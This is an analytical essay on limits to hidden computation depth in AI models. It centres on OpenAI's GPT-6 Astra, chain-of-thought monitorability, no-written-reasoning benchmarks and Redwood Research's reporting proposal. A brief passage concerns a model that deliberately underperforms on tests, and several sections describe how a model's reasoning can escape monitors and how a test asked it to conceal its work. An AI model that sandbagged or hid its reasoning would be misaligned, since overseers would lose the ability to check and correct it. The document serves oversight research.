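Limits on loss would fall somewhere between the two. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree on levels of loss, together with other measurements, and promise not to pass each level until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Mowshowitz notes that loss doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining, and that companies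 using different tokens and test data can't easily compare their figures.

Such a limit would address a major cause of hidden ability that a depth limit doesn't. It would also hold models back much more, because lower loss makes them better at nearly everything. Ivanov estimates that the limit could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if his results for open models apply to the leading companies. A company trying to compete would give up far more by accepting it than by avoiding hundreds of hidden passes that current models can't use well.

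Publishing the relationship between loss and time horizons, as draganover proposes, would remove some of depth's advantage. Developers can forecast a model's loss before they train it, so they could use the relationship to forecast its horizon too. The forecast would be least reliable after a change of architecture, because the relationship comes from models with the old architecture. According to Barlark, GPT-6 Astra's score on one benchmark was far above the line fitted to earlier OpenAI models. If a company reported depth alongside loss, outsiders could at least see when a new design had made the old forecasts doubtful.

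## GPT-6 Astra and the problem of checking a limit from outside

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a depth figure for the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. News reports had described Astra as a looped transformer, and his figure suggested that its hidden computation was still fairly short. But he gave the figure in one sentence on social media, and people outside OpenAI have few ways to check it.

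### Reports, statements and guesses

Just before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, citing a person with knowledge of its development. The article, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes the technique as processing the same text several times, which improves the model's answers and leaves less of its thinking in writing. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the article also reported that OpenAI limits the technique to keep the chain of thought readable.

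Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

About four hours after the story appeared, Pachocki replied that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A computation graph maps the operations in a calculation, like the circuits used to define opaque serial depth. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, along with a system card.

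| Claim about Astra | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement |
| Its reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's | OpenAI's tests |
| It can do much more than its predecessor without writing | Tests by OpenAI, AISI and independent researchers |
| It uses a looped transformer | The Information's source |
| OpenAI limits the looping to keep the reasoning readable | The Information, and Kahn's summary of what OpenAI researchers said |
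| It runs three or four loops | A forum author's guess |
| OpenAI could easily raise the number of loops | A possibility that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised |

It is unclear whether OpenAI has confirmed the looping. Kahn writes that Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of the looped design, which would confirm it. But the sentence about GPT-4 doesn't mention loops, and Joshua Achiam, another OpenAI researcher, wrote that he would neither confirm nor deny the report. Tomek Korbak, also at OpenAI, wrote that the day a frontier lab trains a frontier-scale recurrent model would be one of the darkest in the current AI era, and that "this day is not today". He probably meant a model that carries hidden states from one token to the next, not a looped transformer, which is also recurrent in that it reuses its layers.

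Press accounts can't settle the matter. Raschka thinks The Information may have misunderstood the technique or meant a different one. Kahn writes that a looped transformer's only readable output is its final answer, but looped models such as Ouro write out their reasoning like any other model.

### What a factor of two leaves open

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture when it released the model in 2023, so outsiders can't convert "twice GPT-4" into a number of layers or compare it with an open model.

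The figure doesn't determine the number of loops either. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four, assuming that one pass through Astra is somewhat shallower than GPT-4 but at least half as deep. The figure would allow two loops if a pass were as deep as GPT-4 and four if it were half as deep. These counts assume that Astra repeats all of its layers, but Kahn reports that only part of the model loops, which would allow more. If GPT-4 had 100 layers (an invented number), a model with 40 layers that run once and 20 that loop could loop eight times and run 40 + 8 × 20 = 200 layers, twice GPT-4's depth.

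Maarten Baert (2026) points out in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* that Pachocki also didn't specify whether he meant the depth for each token or for a whole answer. The difference matters if the loops share cache space, because the hidden chain can then keep growing with the text. A commenter replied that if Astra's loops shared cache space, some of OpenAI's other statements would border on outright lies. The forum post on Astra's architecture assumes that the model passes no more hidden state between tokens than an ordinary transformer does, but when Baert wrote, OpenAI had not disclosed how the cache worked.

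If the figure holds for whole answers, Astra isn't unusually deep for its time. Redwood Research projects that depth doubles every three to four years in ordinary models, and Astra came out three and a half years after GPT-4. On that trend, an ordinary model released at the same time as Astra would also be about twice as deep as GPT-4.

### A jump in ability without writing

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models. Most of the drop comes from shorter reasoning, which gives a monitor less evidence. When Astra reasons at greater length, much of the gap with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, closes. Astra is also much better at following instructions about the form of its reasoning, which OpenAI treats as an early warning sign. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than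 with Sol.

Long reasoning still showed up in the text. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that normally take it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve and told it to conceal the work. A monitor with access to both the reasoning and the actions detected this every time. This fits the argument by Korbak and colleagues that long chains of serial steps have to pass through the chain of thought. But Astra can do more than earlier models before it needs to write anything.

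AISI estimated that Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics without a chain of thought is 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. At one doubling a year, that increase would have taken about three years. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems or their solutions in training, which could have inflated the estimate. The news report cited earlier gives somewhat higher figures for AISI's tests but a similar increase.

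*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar but less certain figure from a broader set of tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks. Because it failed so few long tasks, the fitted curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours for the short-answer tasks, with almost no upper limit on the uncertainty. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour.

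A commenter objected that Astra might well succeed on some tasks of two to four hours, and concluded only that the horizon is probably above eight minutes. Even that would be a surprise, because the same researchers had predicted that models might exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

### LatentMathBench

Baert created a test called LatentMathBench that reduces the risk of contamination by generating its problems at random. Each problem gives starting values for some variables, then a long list of updates, and asks for one final value. For example, a problem might start with *a* = 8, *b* = 9, *c* = 2 and *d* = 3, and continue:

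- *b* = *b* − *d*, so *b* is now 6
- *d* = *a* + 1, so *d* is now 9
- *b* = *b* − *c*, so *b* is now 4
- *c* = *d* − *b*, so *c* is now 5

The model is given the updates but not the results, and must answer with a single number. Baert checked that it used no reasoning tokens. The problems Astra could solve half the time were about four times as long as those for Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as long as those for GPT-4.

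Baert then found that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long problem with one variable without doing all the steps. Some operations make this easier. For instance, whole-number division often gives small results, so a model can guess well without knowing the exact inputs.

Two more versions of the test block the most obvious shortcuts. One only swaps the values of variables, and the other uses addition, subtraction and exclusive-or, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit. These operations can produce any value, so guessing helps less. Every model scored lower on the new versions, but Astra still outperformed the others by roughly a factor of three.

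Baert concludes that depth, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor guide to how many steps a model can do without writing. The results support that without contradicting Pachocki. A network can combine swaps in pairs, like the terms of a sum, and then pair the results, instead of following the list one swap at a time. This way, 100 swaps need only about seven rounds. Three times as many steps therefore don't require three times as many layers, and better training can also help a model use the layers it has.

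The test also depended on companies allowing it. When Baert tried it on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic's service blocked the requests under its rules against reverse engineering.

### Greater capability or a new design

OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to greater capability. According to Korbak, the drop comes from a jump in intelligence and not from changes in architecture or from training that directly graded the chain of thought. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons for the wider decline, none of which involves architecture:

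- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise. This makes it harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't write anything down.

OpenAI is more cautious in the system card. It is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It reports that this control is correlated with a greater ability to reason without writing, but doesn't rule out architecture as a cause of that ability. In its November study, OpenAI listed some architectural changes among the things that can increase this ability.

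*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the jump is too large for greater capability to explain fully. Its author would have expected a model as capable as Astra to have a horizon of five to nine minutes, not 30. Other possible causes include looping, accidental training pressure on the chain of thought, and training data that describes how AI companies monitor their models.

A modest increase in depth could explain the unexpected part of the jump without contradicting Pachocki. Going from between five and nine minutes to 30.9 minutes takes 1.8 to 2.6 doublings. If each doubling requires roughly 1.3 times as many layers, Astra would need 1.6 to 2 times as many layers as Sol. However, the 1.3 figure is uncertain, repeated layers probably help less than new ones, and Sol's depth isn't public.

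The results on individual tasks are mixed. The table shows accuracy without written reasoning, in percent, from the same tests as the 19-minute estimate.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
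| School exam questions (multiple choice) | 81 | 89 |

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* points to much higher scores on tasks that require serial reasoning, which is what extra depth should produce. But Sudoku also needs many dependent steps, and Astra improved little on it. Adding 500 meaningless filler tokens raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 points. Filler adds no depth, so depth isn't the only thing limiting Astra on these problems.

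These tests can't distinguish between the two explanations, because Astra differs from earlier models in many ways. OpenAI could get better evidence by training two smaller models that differ only in looping and comparing what they can do without writing out intermediate steps.

The answer matters for any limit on depth. If looping caused much of the jump, a limit of twice GPT-4's depth was too loose to prevent it. If greater capability caused it, a stricter limit would have helped less, and later models will probably be even harder to monitor at the same depth. *Astra is hard to monitor* calls the second possibility the worst case, because developers could remove a harmful design choice but would be reluctant to give up capability.

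### A loop count that developers can raise

Greenblatt welcomed the depth figure but pointed out that it is consistent with Astra having a "dial" for depth that OpenAI has set low for now. He asked whether OpenAI could get better performance by deploying the model at a much higher depth, perhaps after a tiny bit more training. He also asked whether hidden ability had jumped above the trend, and whether the design makes it natural to scale up depth in future models.

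The current depth OpenAI has given for Astra doesn't answer the first question. Huginn can use more loops than it usually ran in training, but some other looped models get worse when they run more. It is unknown which group Astra belongs to, and its depth at the current setting would look the same either way.

An adjustable loop count makes a limit harder to enforce. A company can't add layers to an ordinary model without training it further, and researchers inside the company would probably notice that training. Raising a loop count might only require changing one setting, as in Huginn. The company could use a low setting for the public and a high one for its own research, or raise the public setting when a competitor pulls ahead. Outsiders couldn't tell whether slower responses came from more loops or from a change in hardware or the number of users.

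The tests without written reasoning suggest that the answer to the second question is yes. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that Astra seems able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head".

Published research is somewhat reassuring on the third question. The larger looped models with public designs use two to four loops, and more loops have often brought little benefit or made training unstable. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* is therefore less worried about a race to hundreds of loops, but calls this a key uncertainty because nobody outside the leading companies knows how looping behaves at their scale. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind isn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but thinks a gradual move to a large number of loops would be very bad.

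A commentator called thebes replied that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. Raschka similarly argues that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token, just as adding ordinary layers does, and doesn't by itself suppress the chain of thought. A looped model might need to write fewer intermediate steps, but so might a larger ordinary model.

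This is a good reason not to single out looped models at a given depth. The forum author even guesses that they are slightly easier to monitor, because repeating the same weights restricts what the layers can compute. But models of equal depth can still differ in hidden ability. In the nested arithmetic tests by Zhu and colleagues, small looped models did far better than an ordinary model that ran the same number of layers.

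The reply also doesn't cover what happens after training. The forum author agrees that the two designs are equally concerning at the same maximum depth, but is more worried about looping overall. Training a very deep ordinary model is slow and expensive, whereas a developer can train a looped model cheaply with few loops and raise the number after training. The author therefore thinks a hidden depth of 10,000 operations is much more likely to appear in a looped model. That is about 25 passes of GPT-3, by the count used there of about 400 operations per pass.

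### Redwood Research's reporting proposal

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) described how AI companies could make such claims checkable. Companies would report on all near-frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier, including internal prototypes. A company can abandon a hard-to-monitor design more easily while it is still a prototype, and outside researchers would learn about the design before it reached the public.

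Companies would publish the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across these models, ideally including the depth of the deepest model in more than trivial use and of the models that staff use most. They would also publish their counting method and apply it to open models, so that they could report each depth as a multiple of a public one. Outsiders would learn far more from "2.5 times as deep as Gemma 3 27B" than from a comparison with GPT-4. Companies should also disclose whether agents exchange hidden states or store shared memories as hidden states.

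Outside evaluators would check the figures without having to see the architecture. Redwood Research suggests that evaluators could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims. This arrangement partly answers a common objection to disclosure. Achiam, for example, argued that revealing how companies train and run frontier models helps others catch up, so any disclosure would need an extraordinary public interest to justify it.

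Companies could also measure ability without written reasoning, alongside depth or instead of it. They would combine scores on many tests into one index for ability without written reasoning and another for overall capability, then compare the two. Suppose that in past models each 10-point rise in overall capability came with a 5-point rise in ability without written reasoning. A new design that raised the first by 10 points and the second by 15 would stand out. Companies would first train the models on similar tasks, so that a low score didn't just reflect lack of practice.

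Redwood Research also asks companies to share evidence about monitorability, ideally from stress tests that check whether prompting or further training can make a model reason without showing it in the text. Outside experts would see the full results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, with trade secrets removed. This might happen every six months and whenever a new design greatly increased depth.

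Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which designs it considers risky, what test results would show that such a design can be monitored safely, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability. Companies would also disclose roughly how much computing power and how many researchers they devote to risky designs.

### Which breaches each part could detect

Each part of the proposal could reveal some breaches and miss others. Some entries below are inferred from how the measures work.

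| Part | Could detect | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Depth figures | A much deeper design, including in an internal prototype | Greater hidden ability at the same depth, or caches shared between agents with little added depth |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | A false figure, or a loop setting raised after the report | A change known to only a few loyal employees, or an honest mistake in the count |
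| Tests without written reasoning | A jump in hidden ability from any cause | Extra depth that the model can't yet use, or a model that deliberately underperforms |
| Monitorability stress tests | Reasoning that is missing from the text, whatever the depth | Concealment that the testers fail to bring out |
| Published policy | Conduct that breaks the company's own rules | Anything the rules leave out |

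The depth figures are especially weak for models with adjustable loops. If they describe only models as the company currently runs them, a model set to four loops gets the same figure whether or not it would work well at 40. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose enough for outsiders to judge what a design could do. For a looped model, companies could do this, and answer Greenblatt's first question directly, by also reporting the highest number of loops at which performance still improves, both before and after a little further training.

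Depth reports can also lag behind changes to the model. If a company reported four loops in January and switched to eight in February, its next report might not appear until July. Until then, only an employee or a new test of ability could reveal the change. Outside researchers could repeat a test such as LatentMathBench every week, but OpenAI has no plans to offer a version of Astra with reasoning turned off. Baert had to suppress the reasoning with a prompt and then check that it had worked.

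Outside review of a company's evidence has a precedent. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's evidence that accidental training on chains of thought had done little harm. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying the affected models. But OpenAI had disclosed the incident itself, so the review doesn't show that outsiders would find a change that a company wanted to hide.

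### What companies have offered so far

OpenAI promised additional chain-of-thought monitoring for Astra on the day of The Information's report, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. In the system card, it pledged not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. It didn't specify the limit, but said it would share more about its approach in the coming months. Kahn reports that Pachocki also promised more details about Astra's architecture.

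OpenAI published its monitorability study and its pretraining loss record in November, and Anthropic released its own loss curve in December. Outsiders can use loss to track one cause of hidden ability, but they can't tell from it how many loops a model runs or whether a company could raise the number.

In his essay, Pachocki also calls for companies' safety policies to become widely mandated standards for continued development, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, compared the argument over Astra to debating a public company's finances on social media instead of reading audited accounts. He wants a law that gives independent experts access to AI companies' architectural decisions and lets them report to the government and the public.

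The EU already has a way to collect some of this information. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) explains that companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model by the time it goes on the market. The report covers the company's evaluations and safety measures, along with any reports from outside evaluators. It must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, so that others can assess the results. These samples could help regulators check what a model wrote, but checking a depth figure would still require access to the model's design or to the people who built it.
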